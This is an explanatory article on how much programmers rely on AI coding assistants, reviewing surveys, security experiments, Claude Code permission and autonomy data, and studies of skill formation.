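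Stack Overflow's 2026 survey won't easily show whether more developers are stopping using AI. According to Our World in Data, the survey question changed from whether developers use AI in their "development process" to whether they use AI tools or agents in their role at work. A developer who uses an assistant only for a hobby project might therefore have answered yes in 2025 and no in 2026 without changing any habits.

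In interviews after the web page task, 13 of Tie and colleagues' participants said that for similar work in future they would rather write the code themselves or ask an expert. Only five wanted to continue with ChatGPT. Four said the session hadn't made them more confident, because they didn't understand the code or felt they needed to be able to program independently. One professional had working code from ChatGPT but "still had no idea how the hierarchy worked". The participants had used GPT-4 or GPT-4o once on an unfamiliar task, so their preferences may have changed as the tools improved.

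Another professional developer would not let ChatGPT touch any functional part of a website at work, "just because it could break down", and preferred to write those parts by hand.

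## Over-reliance: definition, measurement and experiments

A developer who doesn't use ChatGPT for any functional part of a website will never accept faulty code from it for those parts, but will also miss any good code it would have written. A fair measure of reliance therefore has to count both the faulty code developers accept and the good code they miss by relying on an assistant too little.

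### Reliance and trust

Over-reliance means accepting an assistant's answer when it is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting an answer when it is right. Appropriate reliance avoids both. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), which examines how researchers measure reliance, uses a definition of appropriate reliance that requires people to tell right advice from wrong and to act on the difference. A programmer can fail at the second part alone, for example by noticing that three shares of 333 cents look odd but committing the bill-splitting function without adding them up.

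Reliance is a behaviour, while trust is an attitude. A programmer who distrusts an assistant may still commit its code to meet a deadline, and one who trusts it completely may still run every test because the company requires it. Research on automation, as O'Brien and colleagues summarise it, aims for calibrated trust, in which people rely on a system about as much as its reliability justifies. By that standard, more trust is an improvement only if the system is reliable enough to justify it.

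### Why a 90% acceptance rate reveals neither

Suppose an assistant gives a programmer 80 right answers and 20 wrong ones, and the programmer accepts 78 of the right ones and 12 of the wrong ones.

| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 78 | 2 | 80 |
| Wrong answers | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

Each rate uses only one row of the table:

over-reliance rate = wrong answers accepted ÷ all wrong answers = 12 ÷ 20 = 60%

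under-reliance rate = right answers rejected ÷ all right answers = 2 ÷ 80 = 2.5%

The acceptance rate mixes the two rows. This programmer accepts 90 of 100 answers, but so could programmers with very different judgement.

| Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Acceptance rate | Over-reliance | Under-reliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 10 | 90% | 50% | 0% |
| 78 | 12 | 90% | 60% | 2.5% |
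| 70 | 20 | 90% | 100% | 12.5% |

The programmer in the last row accepts every wrong answer and rejects ten good ones, which is worse than accepting everything. A product dashboard that records only acceptances would show all three programmers as identical. Knowing that 20 answers were wrong narrows the range a little, because someone who rejects only ten answers must have accepted at least ten wrong ones, but in real projects nobody has marked the answers right or wrong.

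The over-reliance rate measures how well the programmer catches errors, but the number of errors that slip through also depends on how many the assistant makes. A high rate therefore doesn't necessarily mean a lot of faulty code. In the example, 12 of the 90 accepted answers are wrong, or about 13%. If a better assistant gets 95 of 100 answers right and the programmer is no more careful than before, the over-reliance rate is still 60%, but only three wrong answers get through, about 3% of those accepted.

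### What counts as accepting, and compared with what

Programmers rarely just accept or reject code. They may keep part of a function, or accept all of it and delete it later. A coding agent edits files directly, so a programmer who does nothing has accepted its edits.

The harm from over-reliance also depends on what the programmer would have done without the assistant. Someone who would have written the same cent-losing function unaided is no worse off for accepting it, although this still counts as over-reliance. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* warns that agreement with an AI doesn't show whether the person was right to begin with or how the advice changed the decision. With a short question, researchers can find out by asking people for their own answer, showing them the AI's, and asking again, but with a programming task, participants would have to write the program twice. Most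 experiments with programmers therefore give some people an assistant and others none, then compare the finished code. This can show whether the assistant helped, but not how many wrong answers each person accepted.

Some researchers define over-reliance by a different outcome. *Offloading Score* (2026) proposes a measure of how much people rely on an AI and argues that calling any amount excessive requires choosing what the person stands to lose. In its example, that is understanding of the code. Participants answered questions about the system they had just submitted, and each answer scored 0 if incorrect, 0.33 if partially correct, 0.67 if mostly correct and 1 if fully correct. The researchers treated an average of 0.33 as good enough. By this standard, a programmer could over-rely on a correct bill function by committing it without understanding how it works. That is a concern for whoever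 has to repair the function later, but it is a separate problem from accepting a wrong answer, and the rates of the two problems could move in opposite directions.

### Two early experiments on security

Much of the experimental work concerns security, because insecure code often runs without showing the programmer an error message, and researchers can check it against a list of known weaknesses.

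The best-known result comes from *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (Perry, Srivastava and colleagues, 2023). According to *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security* (Jost, Horstmann and colleagues, 2026), 47 students and professionals worked on security-related tasks in Python, JavaScript and C, some with an assistant based on Codex, an early OpenAI model for code. Participants with the assistant wrote less secure code than those without it but were more likely to believe their code was secure. Participants with security experience were less inclined to trust and copy the assistant's output.

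Sandoval and colleagues found much less harm. They had 58 students write a shopping list program in C, some with help from a different version of Codex, and examined the code by hand for weaknesses. Students with the assistant produced critical security bugs at a rate at most 10% higher than the others, and possibly no higher. Their programs also worked better.

The two experiments may be compatible, because they used different tasks, participants and models. Perry and colleagues chose tasks in which security was the main difficulty, while the other experiment used a shopping list, an ordinary exercise in which a careless programmer can mishandle memory. An assistant could plausibly do more harm when the programmer has to know a security rule that the prompt doesn't mention.

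Neither experiment yields an over-reliance rate, because the researchers scored finished programs, whose weaknesses may come from the assistant or from the person. The finding about confidence also concerns trust. Someone who feels sure of insecure code has less reason to check it, which makes over-reliance more likely, but feeling sure doesn't show that the person over-relied on the assistant.

In an experiment by Asare and colleagues, 25 students and professionals did two tasks in C with and without GitHub Copilot. Their code was more secure with Copilot on the harder task, but Copilot made no difference on the easier one. Programmers were copying insecure code from convenient sources before they had AI assistants. In an older laboratory test of 54 Android developers by Acar and colleagues, those who used Stack Overflow wrote less secure code than those who used official documentation or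 books.

### Newer experiments with Copilot and Gemini

In a larger experiment with Google's Gemini, Jost and colleagues hired freelance developers on Upwork to build part of a web application in which users register, log in, and add or delete links. One group used no AI, another used the free version of Gemini, and a third the paid version. Each program could earn five points, one for storing passwords safely and one for each of four common weaknesses it avoided, such as letting a visitor's input run as a database command. The researchers told all the developers to pay attention to security.

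Among the 159 developers in the final sample, security did not differ significantly between the groups. This is reassuring compared with Perry and colleagues' result, but it doesn't prove that Gemini had no effect. The researchers chose the sample size to give an 80% chance of detecting a medium-sized difference, so they could easily have missed a small one.

They also had trouble getting participants to follow their group assignments, much as METR did. In a trial run, one participant quit after learning that AI was not allowed, so the researchers hid from later participants that the study was about AI. They still had to exclude seven people from the no-AI group for using AI, and 23 from the other two groups for using the wrong tool or none. If the excluded developers were unusually keen on AI or unusually wary of it, the remaining groups are less comparable than the groups originally assigned.

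Mousavi, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage*, gave 44 professional developers two Java tasks, one with Copilot and one without. Copilot ran on GPT-4o, so this is also a test of an older model. For each task, half the developers had Copilot, and the researchers varied the order so that neither practice nor tiredness should favour one condition.

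The tasks used security APIs, which are ready-made functions for things like encryption and logging in. In one task, developers had to open an encrypted connection to a server. A program should check the server's certificate, a digital proof of identity, before sending anything. A common mistake is to accept every certificate. The connection then works in ordinary tests, but an attacker can pose as the server and read what the user sends. Programmers can't find this mistake by running the code unless they test it with a false certificate.

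With Copilot, developers produced more working code. Some insecure patterns became slightly less common, but security didn't improve significantly overall. Although the researchers had told all participants that security would be evaluated, only two mentioned it in their prompts, and many didn't recognise that their finished code was insecure. *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026), based on coding sessions with professional engineers, likewise found that assistants leave out security measures unless someone asks for them.

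When Mousavi and colleagues later tried prompts that asked for specific security measures, Copilot corrected only some of the mistakes, so more careful prompts would not have been enough. It is also hard to say how much of the developers' false confidence Copilot caused, because developers widely misused security APIs before they had assistants.

Together, the experiments only weakly support the claim that assistants make code less secure. The evidence is stronger for the narrower claim that an assistant can help a programmer get a program working without making it secure. Many programmers decide they have finished once the program works.

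### A dangerous command among harmless ones

To measure over-reliance directly, researchers need to know which answers are wrong and record who accepts them. Kabir and colleagues came close when they compared ChatGPT with Stack Overflow. Their 12 participants failed to recognise 39% of the incorrect ChatGPT answers as wrong, which is an over-reliance rate if this counts as accepting them. Jost and colleagues describe a laboratory experiment by Oh and colleagues in which some of the 30 professional developers used a tool rigged to suggest insecure code. These developers were more likely to write insecure code as a result.

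A much larger test concerns commands that an agent asks permission to run. In Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the company reports that a research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. The testers worked in a special test environment. They knew that the vendor was evaluating them, but not on what. At some point in each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. (Approving it did no damage, because only the text had changed.)

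Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) refused the dangerous command and 910 accepted it, an over-reliance rate of about 86%. Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. The obvious explanation is that they became less attentive, though testers who reached 50 requests may have been clicking faster from the start.

There are two reasons to doubt that 86% of developers would approve such a command on a computer that holds their own work. First, the testers had little to lose, because the project wasn't theirs and some may have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do real harm. Second, Anthropic published the result to support replacing most approval requests with an automated check, so it had an interest in showing that people approve too readily. The test does show that people asked for approval can check very little,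 even when reading one line would be enough.

Anthropic reports that people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests in ordinary use, and suspects that many approve by reflex. The approval rate alone doesn't show this, because nearly all the requests may have been for safe commands, and approving a safe command is appropriate reliance. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, so they don't approve everything they are shown. Plans appear less often than permission requests and concern what the user wants built, which probably makes them easier to judge and more interesting to read. But users may also reject a plan because they have thought of a better idea.

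### Security weaknesses in real commits

SWE-chat contains evidence from real projects, although nobody planted errors in them. Baumann and colleagues looked for security weaknesses by running Semgrep, a program that searches code for known risky patterns, on each project before and after a commit. They counted the findings that appeared or disappeared in the changed files. They divided the work into three modes according to who wrote the committed code: the human alone, both the human and the agent, or almost entirely the agent (vibe coding).

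| Who wrote the committed code | Weaknesses introduced per 1,000 added lines | Weaknesses fixed per 1,000 added lines |
|---|---|---|
| Human only | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| Human and agent | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| Vibe coding | 0.47 | 0.08 |
| All | 0.13 | 0.05 |

Vibe coding introduced about one weakness in every 2,100 lines, nearly four times the rate when people wrote all the code (one in 8,300). Commits that combined human and agent code had a rate close to the human-only one, so using an agent doesn't by itself explain the difference.

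Part of the explanation may well be that people who let the agent write everything stop checking and let weaknesses through. But users chose how to work, and they may have chosen vibe coding for different projects. A website with user accounts and a database gives Semgrep much more to find than a collection of small scripts. People who prefer vibe coding may also know less about security, in which case their own code might have been no safer.

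The definition of vibe coding adds to the difference, as it does for code survival. If a programmer rewrites an unsafe database query by hand, the commit may count as joint work rather than vibe coding.

The overall rate of 0.13 is also surprisingly low. It is barely above the human-only rate, which is possible only if vibe coding contributed no more than a few per cent of all added lines. Vibe coding accounts for 41.1% of sessions, so the human-only commits must contain a very large number of lines. If many of those lines are copied libraries, data or files generated by other programs, they would lower the human-only rate without showing that people write safer code.

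A Semgrep finding isn't a confirmed vulnerability. The risky pattern may be in a part of the program that no attacker can reach, and the tool misses weaknesses that match none of its patterns. To show that vibe coding itself causes the difference, researchers would have to give similar programmers similar tasks and randomly assign some to review and edit the agent's code and others to accept it unchanged.

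### What developers report about trust

Surveys of trust reach far more people than experiments do, but they measure how people feel, not what they do. Stack Overflow's *2025 Developer Survey Reveals Trust in AI at an All Time Low* (2025) reports that 46% of developers didn't trust the accuracy of AI tools, up from 31% the year before, and that 29% did, down from 40%. Over the same year, the share who used AI tools or planned to use them rose from 76% to 84%. Reported trust fell while actual or planned use rose, which is a good reason not to treat a survey of trust as a measure of reliance.

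Part of the fall in trust may come from a change in the questionnaire. Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026) mentions that the 2025 survey added a neutral answer, which drew responses away from the others. This could help explain why fewer people expressed trust, but not why more expressed distrust, since a neutral option should have reduced that share too.

Trust also varied widely by country, from 56% in India to 22% in Germany among the ten countries with the most respondents. Developers in both countries have access to much the same tools, so unless they use them for very different work, trust is probably poorly calibrated in at least one of the two countries.

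In 2026, Stack Overflow asked about trust in a more useful way. The table shows the answers of 14,304 respondents.

| Answer in 2026 | Share |
|---|---|
| Trust it when they can easily verify the output | 48.0% |
| Trust it for many tasks, but not important decisions | 16.3% |
| Trust it for low-risk tasks only | 16.3% |
| Don't trust it for most tasks | 12.3% |
| Trust it for many tasks, including important decisions | 6.6% |
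| Not sure, or don't use AI tools | 0.5% |

Stack Overflow adds up every answer that includes some trust and reports a rise from 31% in 2025 (published at the time as 29%) to more than 87% in 2026. The two years aren't comparable, because the 2025 question didn't offer answers like these. Someone who distrusted AI in general but used it for code they could test might have chosen "distrust" in 2025 and the first row of this table in 2026. Counting only the people who trust AI for many tasks gives 23% for 2026, which would look like a fall.

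Nearly half of the respondents said their trust depends on whether the output is easy to verify. This is close to calibrated trust, if they do verify the output and judge correctly what is easy to verify. The bill function seems easy to verify because a test on 900 cents takes a few seconds and passes, but that test doesn't show whether the function works for other amounts.

### Experienced users approve more and interrupt more

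Researchers can also study reliance by tracking how behaviour changes over time. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how people supervise Claude Code as they gain experience with it. At the time, the agent asked before each action by default, but users could let it proceed without asking. Users with fewer than 50 sessions did this in about 20% of sessions, and the share rose to more than 40% by 750 sessions.

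Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with about 5% for new users with around ten sessions. Anthropic attributes this to a change in how people supervise. A new user who approves every action can stop a bad one by declining it, so they have little need to interrupt. An experienced user lets the agent work and steps in when something goes wrong.

This makes sense, and it is a good reason not to treat automatic approval as proof of over-reliance. Automatic approval also explains some of the rise in interruptions, because once users have switched off approval requests, they can only stop the agent mid-task by interrupting it. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes the same finding less favourably, as experienced users granting more freedom without intervening much more often. Both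 descriptions fit the figures, since the interruption rate nearly doubled but more than nine in ten turns still passed without an interruption.

Users also interrupt agents for reasons other than errors. Anthropic had Claude classify 500,000 interruptions. In 32%, the user was supplying missing technical context or a correction, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Other users had already received enough help (7%), wanted to do the next step themselves (7%) or had changed their requirements (5%).

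The averages may not reflect changes in individual behavior. People who reach 750 sessions are a committed minority, and they may have approved actions automatically from the beginning. Automatic approval is also off by default, so some new users probably wanted it but hadn't yet found out how to turn it on.

People supervised agents less on complex tasks. Through Anthropic's programming interface, which other companies use to build their own products, 87% of the actions agents took on the simplest tasks had some form of human involvement, compared with 67% on highly complex tasks. Approving every step becomes impractical when a task has hundreds of them, but errors on these tasks may also be the hardest to spot afterwards.

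Less intervention can be appropriate if the agent has improved. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on Anthropic staff's hardest tasks doubled, while average interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. If those successes were real, staff had fewer errors to correct. The user data don't include a comparable record of which actions were wrong, so they can't show whether experienced users let more or fewer errors through.

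### The argument from unchecked code

Much of this evidence appears in a simple argument that programmers rely on assistants too much:

1. Programmers often accept generated code or actions without checking them.
2. Some of what they accept in this way is wrong.
3. Accepting a wrong answer is over-reliance.
4. Programmers therefore over-rely on assistants.

The first premise has good support. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips all permission requests. But accepting code into a working copy is different from releasing it to customers. In *Exploring Dependence, Overreliance, and Addiction Related Behaviors* (2026), a survey of software engineers, most respondents rejected deploying generated code without review. They may be describing their standards more than their habits, but the distinction is sensible. The study also found that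 they increasingly centred their search for information on language models. It argues that appropriate reliance includes knowing when documentation, colleagues or their own experience should guide a decision instead.

The argument is valid if over-reliance means only that programmers accept some wrong answers. People who make it usually want the stronger conclusion that programmers should check more, which follows only if the missing checks would have been worth the time.

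Suppose an answer has a chance *p* of being wrong, a check would catch the error with probability *d*, and an error that the check misses costs *L* extra minutes later. Checking saves time on average if it takes fewer minutes than

p × d × L

If there is a 20% chance of error and a six-minute check catches 60% of errors, the check is worthwhile only if a missed error would waste more than 50 minutes. An error in a chart for tomorrow's meeting would probably waste less than that, because the chart's author will see it immediately and can ask for another chart.

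Errors also take less time to deal with, on average, when something else can catch them. If there is a 90% chance that the project's tests find the error and it takes five minutes to deal with, and a 10% chance that it reaches customers and takes 300, the average is 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 300 = 34.5 minutes. The programmer can reasonably skip the six-minute check. Programmers who do this will occasionally accept a wrong answer, which counts towards the over-reliance rate even though the decision was sound. A rate of zero would usually mean that the programmer spends too long checking.

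This is a strong reply for errors that are visible and do little harm. It is much weaker for security, where later steps may miss the error and the harm can fall on customers who had no say in the decision. It also depends on programmers estimating the harm from errors reasonably well, but many of Mousavi and colleagues' participants didn't know that their code had a weakness.

Research cited by O'Brien and colleagues found that people rely on an AI more when checking its output takes more effort. They may be sensibly weighing that effort against the harm an error could do, or they may be considering only the effort, which they feel at once, and ignoring the harm from an error they may never see. In the test with the dangerous command, checking meant reading a single line, so effort can hardly excuse the testers, and their best excuse is that the computer wasn't theirs.

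O'Brien and colleagues also mention two findings from experiments with other AI decision aids. Explanations can make people rely on an AI more, whether or not it is right. People over-rely less when they engage with the task before seeing the AI's answer, though this takes more effort. A programmer could apply this to the bill function by working out by hand how to split ten cents among three people before looking at the code.

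### The argument from pushback

The opposite argument starts from how often programmers complain:

1. Users push back on about half of an agent's turns, if interruptions count as pushback.
2. People who object this often must be evaluating what the agent does.
3. People who evaluate an agent's work don't accept its errors.
4. Programmers therefore don't over-rely on agents.

The SWE-chat data support the first premise, and the second is reasonable within limits. These users often object to what appears on the screen, so they aren't passively approving everything.

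The third premise is false because pushback records the errors that programmers noticed, while the over-reliance rate depends on the ones they missed. Suppose again that a programmer receives 100 answers, 20 of them wrong, and objects to 50. If those 50 include all 20 wrong answers, the over-reliance rate is zero. If every objection concerns the colour of a button or a change of plan, the programmer has accepted all 20 wrong answers and the rate is 100%. A pushback rate of 50% is therefore compatible with any over-reliance rate from zero to 100%.

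Programmers can push back often and still miss many errors, because pushback and missed errors can both rise when the agent does poor work. A programmer who catches 40 of 60 wrong answers pushes back far more than one who catches four of five, but also misses 20 errors instead of one.

In SWE-chat, users pushed back about as often in vibe coding sessions as in collaborative ones, although the vibe coding commits introduced about three times as many security weaknesses per line.

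## Experience and skill in recovering from errors

Whether someone recognises an error in code depends partly on what they know about its subject. If a function splits 1,000 cents into three shares of 333, an accountant who has never programmed may see at once that a cent is missing, while an experienced programmer may check only that the function runs.

### Three kinds of experience

Experience can mean years of programming, familiarity with a particular language or project, or practice with the assistant. The table shows how each could help someone recover from the error in the bill function.

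| Step | Programming in general | The language or project | The assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing the error | Tries a total that doesn't divide evenly | Knows that the project's accounts must balance | Doubts a report that everything works |
| Diagnosing it | Follows the numbers through the code | Knows that the double slash drops the remainder | Suspects that the assistant never received the rule |
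| Describing it | Gives the input, the result and the expected result | Names the file and the rule | Knows how much background to supply |
| Repairing it | Writes a loop that hands out the spare cents | Reuses the project's own function for splitting money | Knows when to start a fresh session |

General programming experience should help most with diagnosing and repairing errors, knowledge of the project should help most with noticing them, and practice with the assistant should help most with describing them. A programmer can have one kind of experience without the others.

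Some evidence suggests that practice with the assistant matters. Anthropic (2026) examined a week of conversations on Claude.ai, its general chat service. People who had signed up at least six months earlier were about five percentage points more likely than newer users to have a successful conversation, as judged by Claude. Among people doing the same kind of task, the difference was about three points. Practice may explain the difference, but people who got poor results may also have left before six months had passed. The figures cover all uses of the service, not only programming.

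General experience seems to affect what people do about errors more than whether they expect them. In *From Prompting to Verification*, Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe (2026) surveyed 162 vibe coders, divided equally into non-developers, novices and professionals. The three groups had similar opinions of the code's quality, but less experienced people relied more on re-prompting than on debugging by hand, and had more trouble understanding the code when it failed. About 45% of the professionals said they always check the code before using it, and the only people who said they never do were non-developers.

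Professionals also used vibe coding more often for work, where mistakes usually have worse consequences, so skill may not be the only reason they check. The groups aren't sharply defined either, since 25 of the 96 people who reported their experience twice, four weeks apart, changed their answer. The scientists whom O'Brien and colleagues studied chose similar checks regardless of experience, although those with less than about four years of programming were more confident in the AI than in themselves.

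### Expertise in Claude Code sessions

*Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (Hitzig, Massenkoff and colleagues, Anthropic, 2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions held by about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. Claude read each transcript and rated the user's expertise at the task on a five-point scale from novice to expert. It based the rating on how precisely users gave directions, what they asked Claude to verify, and whether they tended to correct Claude or be corrected by it.

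This rating measures the expertise a person shows in the task at hand, not their years of programming. A senior engineer asking a first question about the Rust language counts as a beginner. An accountant who has never used Python counts as an expert if they specify exactly which rules a script must apply when reconciling accounts and catch the unusual case it gets wrong.

A session counted as a verified success if Claude judged that the user had achieved their goal and the transcript contained firm evidence, such as passing tests, a matching commit or the user's confirmation. The researchers separately examined troubled sessions, which contained clear signs of failure such as errors, repeated attempts or a frustrated user.

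| Outcome | Novices | Intermediate to expert |
|---|---|---|
| Verified success, all sessions | 15% | 28–33% |
| At least partial success, all sessions | 77% | 91–92% |
| Verified success, troubled sessions | 4% | 15% (experts) |
| At least partial success, troubled sessions | 60% | 80–81% |
| Failure with no code written, troubled sessions | 19% | 5–7% (everyone above novice) |

These figures adjust for the kind of work, its subject and estimated value, the month, and whether the user had a software job. Most of the improvement came between the novice and intermediate levels, so a working knowledge of the task was almost as useful as mastery.

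However, the measures of expertise and success overlap. A user who asks for the right tests looks more expert, and passing tests also count as evidence of success. A user whose session is going badly may look like a novice because Claude keeps correcting them. The size of the gap therefore doesn't show how much difference expertise makes.

Experts' and novices' troubled sessions are also hard to compare because the label can depend on whether the user notices an error. If an expert spots a small error, such as a lost cent, and complains, the session may count as troubled and then as a recovery. If a novice overlooks the same error and thanks Claude, the session can count as a verified success. Experts' troubled sessions may therefore include more small, fixable errors, while novices' successes may include more errors that nobody found. Experts also had more to check, because each of their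 prompts typically led to about 12 actions and 3,200 words of output, compared with five actions and 600 words for novices.

When a session went badly, novices were more likely to end it without working code. In the web page study, professionals gave up on ChatGPT sooner than students as the number of prompts grew, but the professionals could build the page by hand, which many novices can't do.

Users' occupations made less difference than their expertise. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs reached verified success 34% of the time, compared with 29% for everyone else. Hitzig and colleagues conclude that understanding the problem matters more than a coding background. That is plausible for errors like the lost cent, which break a rule the user knows. It is less convincing for security weaknesses that the tests don't catch and an accountant has no reason to suspect. The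 study didn't follow the code after the session, so it can't show which group missed more of these weaknesses.

### Beginners with Copilot and ChatGPT

*The Widening Gap* (Prather, Reeves and colleagues, 2024), an older study, shows in more detail how beginners go wrong. The researchers observed 21 students in an introductory C++ course, tracked their eye movements and asked them to think aloud. The students had 35 minutes to write a program that reads numbers until it receives a zero, then reports whether more were positive or negative. They could use Copilot and ChatGPT.

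Twenty students finished the problem using AI, but nine of them struggled. In an earlier study of the same problem without AI, 11 of 31 students ran out of time and knew they had failed. Prather and colleagues believe that most of the students who struggled in the newer study would also have failed without AI, and that they finished thinking they understood more than they did. The two studies had different students, so this comparison is suggestive at best.

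Copilot's suggestions sometimes led students to misunderstand the problem. It offered one student five numbered variables, and the student deleted one and assumed that the program would always receive four numbers. The finished program passed only one of 25 tests. Copilot led another student to add the numbers up instead of counting them. The student eventually corrected this, but the program still gave wrong results because its counters had no starting value. The student couldn't diagnose this fault. ChatGPT first said the code looked correct, and identified the fault only after the student pointed out that the program still wasn't counting negative numbers.

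Students who worked quickly usually had a plan before they read a suggestion. One student named variables for the current number, the positives and the negatives. This student also compared Copilot's loop with the problem description, and finished in five minutes. Another ignored most suggestions and finished in less than seven minutes.

Struggling students accepted about a third of Copilot's suggestions, and the others accepted about a quarter. But the student who finished in five minutes also accepted a third, while the one who never finished accepted only 18%. The students differed mainly in which suggestions they accepted. Prather and colleagues connect this to computer scientist Marvin Minsky's idea of "negative expertise", or knowing what doesn't work.

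The students came from one small university, and the tools are several generations old. Students with lower grades had more difficulties, but they probably would have without AI too. The recordings are still useful because students' own accounts were unreliable. One student said that ChatGPT "acts like a teacher" but had finished the exercise by copying its program.

### Clarifying the prompt without tracing the code

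In *Understanding Student Perceptions, Mistakes, and Debugging Approaches*, Pădurean, Blake and colleagues (2026) studied more than 900 students learning C at the University of Auckland in 2024. As in the bug-injection study there, the students wrote prompts for GPT-4o mini to solve small exercises, but they could fix the code only by changing their prompts.

In one study, researchers classified 174 students' descriptions of what they did when the generated code was wrong. Students most often clarified the prompt, and many also looked at the problem again. Fewer traced the faulty code or examined the failed tests. Some pasted the test results into the next prompt and relied on the model to find the cause.

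Clarifying made sense because many first prompts left out something important. In an exercise about finding the position of the last zero in a list, 89% of the failed first prompts that the researchers examined didn't properly explain what the function should return. But a student who doesn't trace the code has to guess which detail is missing. In the bill function, following 1,000 cents through the code shows that the division loses one cent. A student who hasn't done this might ask for a "fairer" split instead.

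One student found another way to locate the ambiguity. They sent the same prompt again and compared the different programs that came back, which suggested what the description had left unclear.

The study doesn't show that tracing works better. The only strategy linked to solving more problems was writing code in the prompt, which just 12 students mentioned. Students also described their strategies from memory, and those who traced the code may not have thought to mention it.

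### A trial of learning a new library

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) tested whether people learn less when an assistant helps them with unfamiliar code. The 52 participants used Python at least once a week but had never used Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once. More than half had been coding for at least seven years.

Participants had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks. The first was to write a timer that printed every passing second while other functions ran, and the second was to write a function that retrieved records and handled missing ones. Everyone could search the web, and a randomly chosen half also had a GPT-4o chat assistant that could see their code and write complete solutions.

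Afterwards, everyone took a 14-question quiz without AI, covering concepts, reading code and debugging. According to Anthropic, where the researchers did the work, the AI group averaged 50% and the other group 67%, a statistically significant difference. The paper also reports the difference as 4.15 points out of 27, which is closer to 15 percentage points than 17. The AI group had finished the task about two minutes sooner on average, but that difference could be due to chance.

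The gap was largest on the debugging questions, although Shen and Tamkin hadn't planned this comparison. They suggest that people without AI learned from their errors. The median participant without AI ran into three errors, compared with one for participants with AI. Some of these errors, such as a warning that the program had never waited for a function to run, required understanding Trio. The explanation is plausible, but the trial doesn't establish it because the researchers didn't control how many errors people ran into.

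Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and found six ways of using the assistant:

| Use of the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked a question or two, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it debug or check the code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |
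| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors alone | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |

The 12 people in the top three rows averaged about 33%, while the 12 in the bottom three averaged about 69%, roughly the same as people without AI. This suggests that using an assistant doesn't have to reduce learning. But participants chose how to use it, and those who kept asking for help with debugging may have understood Trio least from the start. The 86% figure is also based on only two people.

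Spending more time on the code didn't by itself raise quiz scores. Participants who typed out the assistant's code by hand took longer than those who pasted it, but scored about the same.

### Whether reliance weakens the skill needed to catch errors

The trial is the best-known evidence for an argument about what happens to programmers over time:

1. Programmers learn to catch errors largely by finding and fixing errors themselves.
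2. They do less of this when they rely on an assistant.
3. Without practice, the skill doesn't develop, or it fades.
4. Catching an assistant's errors requires the same skill.
5. Reliance on assistants therefore makes programmers worse at catching the assistants' errors.

The trial fits the first two premises, since people with AI met fewer errors and trailed the others most on debugging. Evidence from ordinary work is more mixed. In *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026), engineers reported that they break problems into parts less often and read less documentation when they use AI. *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026), which followed professional engineers over time, found that they perceived spending less time writing code, but that their work shifted modestly towards verification. Programmers may therefore get less practice at writing code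 but no less at checking it.

The third premise combines two claims that The Next Web's *Never-skilling* distinguishes. In deskilling, an expert stops practising and gets worse, while in never-skilling, a novice never becomes good. Shen and Tamkin's trial can't show deskilling, because no participant knew the Trio library beforehand and so had no skill with it to lose. It is also weak evidence about novices, because most participants had been coding for seven years or more, although The Next Web describes them as mostly junior. The trial shows that people who could already program learned less about one new library in one session when they used an AI assistant.

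*Agents That Teach* (2026), which argues that coding agents erode skill, overstates the result of a trial. It reports that developers who fully delegated the coding had the "steepest decline in skill formation". Those developers scored 39%, but the ones who relied on the assistant for debugging scored 24%. The trial also didn't measure a decline in anyone's existing ability.

The fourth premise is only partly true. A programmer needs to understand the Python library Trio to notice that a function never ran, but an accountant can catch a broken accounting rule without reading any code. Relying on an assistant for programming doesn't obviously weaken the accountant's knowledge of accounting.

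A quiz taken right after the task also can't measure what happens over months or years. The gap could grow as people miss one lesson after another, or close when they next have to use the library. Participants were paid a flat fee and told to finish as fast as possible, so they had little reason to study code they might never see again. However, Shen and Tamkin expect agents to reduce learning more than chat assistants do, because programmers have to think about the problem to write questions to a chat assistant, though they didn't test this.

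Experiments with longer follow-ups have had mixed results. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT*, Bergh and Vassar (2026) had 55 students complete three C exercises with either ChatGPT or ordinary web search. The ChatGPT group wrote better code (89% against 69%) but remembered less about the exercises, both immediately (41% against 53%) and after 48 hours (39% against 52%). They didn't forget significantly faster, which suggests that they had taken in less during the exercises. However, some questions were about details of the students' own code, and people may forget those details without becoming worse at finding errors. *It's Complicated* (2026) describes an earlier experiment with 69 beginners aged 10 to 17, in which AI help improved performance during practice but made no significant difference to overall correctness on tests without AI, either immediately or a week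 later.

The longest record comes from Codeforces, a website for programming practice and contests, where *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users from 2018 to 2025. Stronger signs of AI use were associated with slower improvement among most users, but not among those linked to the rosters of two elite competitions. The study interprets this to mean that AI harms skill when it replaces practice and can help when it adds to practice. That interpretation fits the different ways participants used the assistant in Shen and Tamkin's trial. But the Codeforces users also chose how to use AI, and those who were losing interest in the contests might have both practised less and used AI more.

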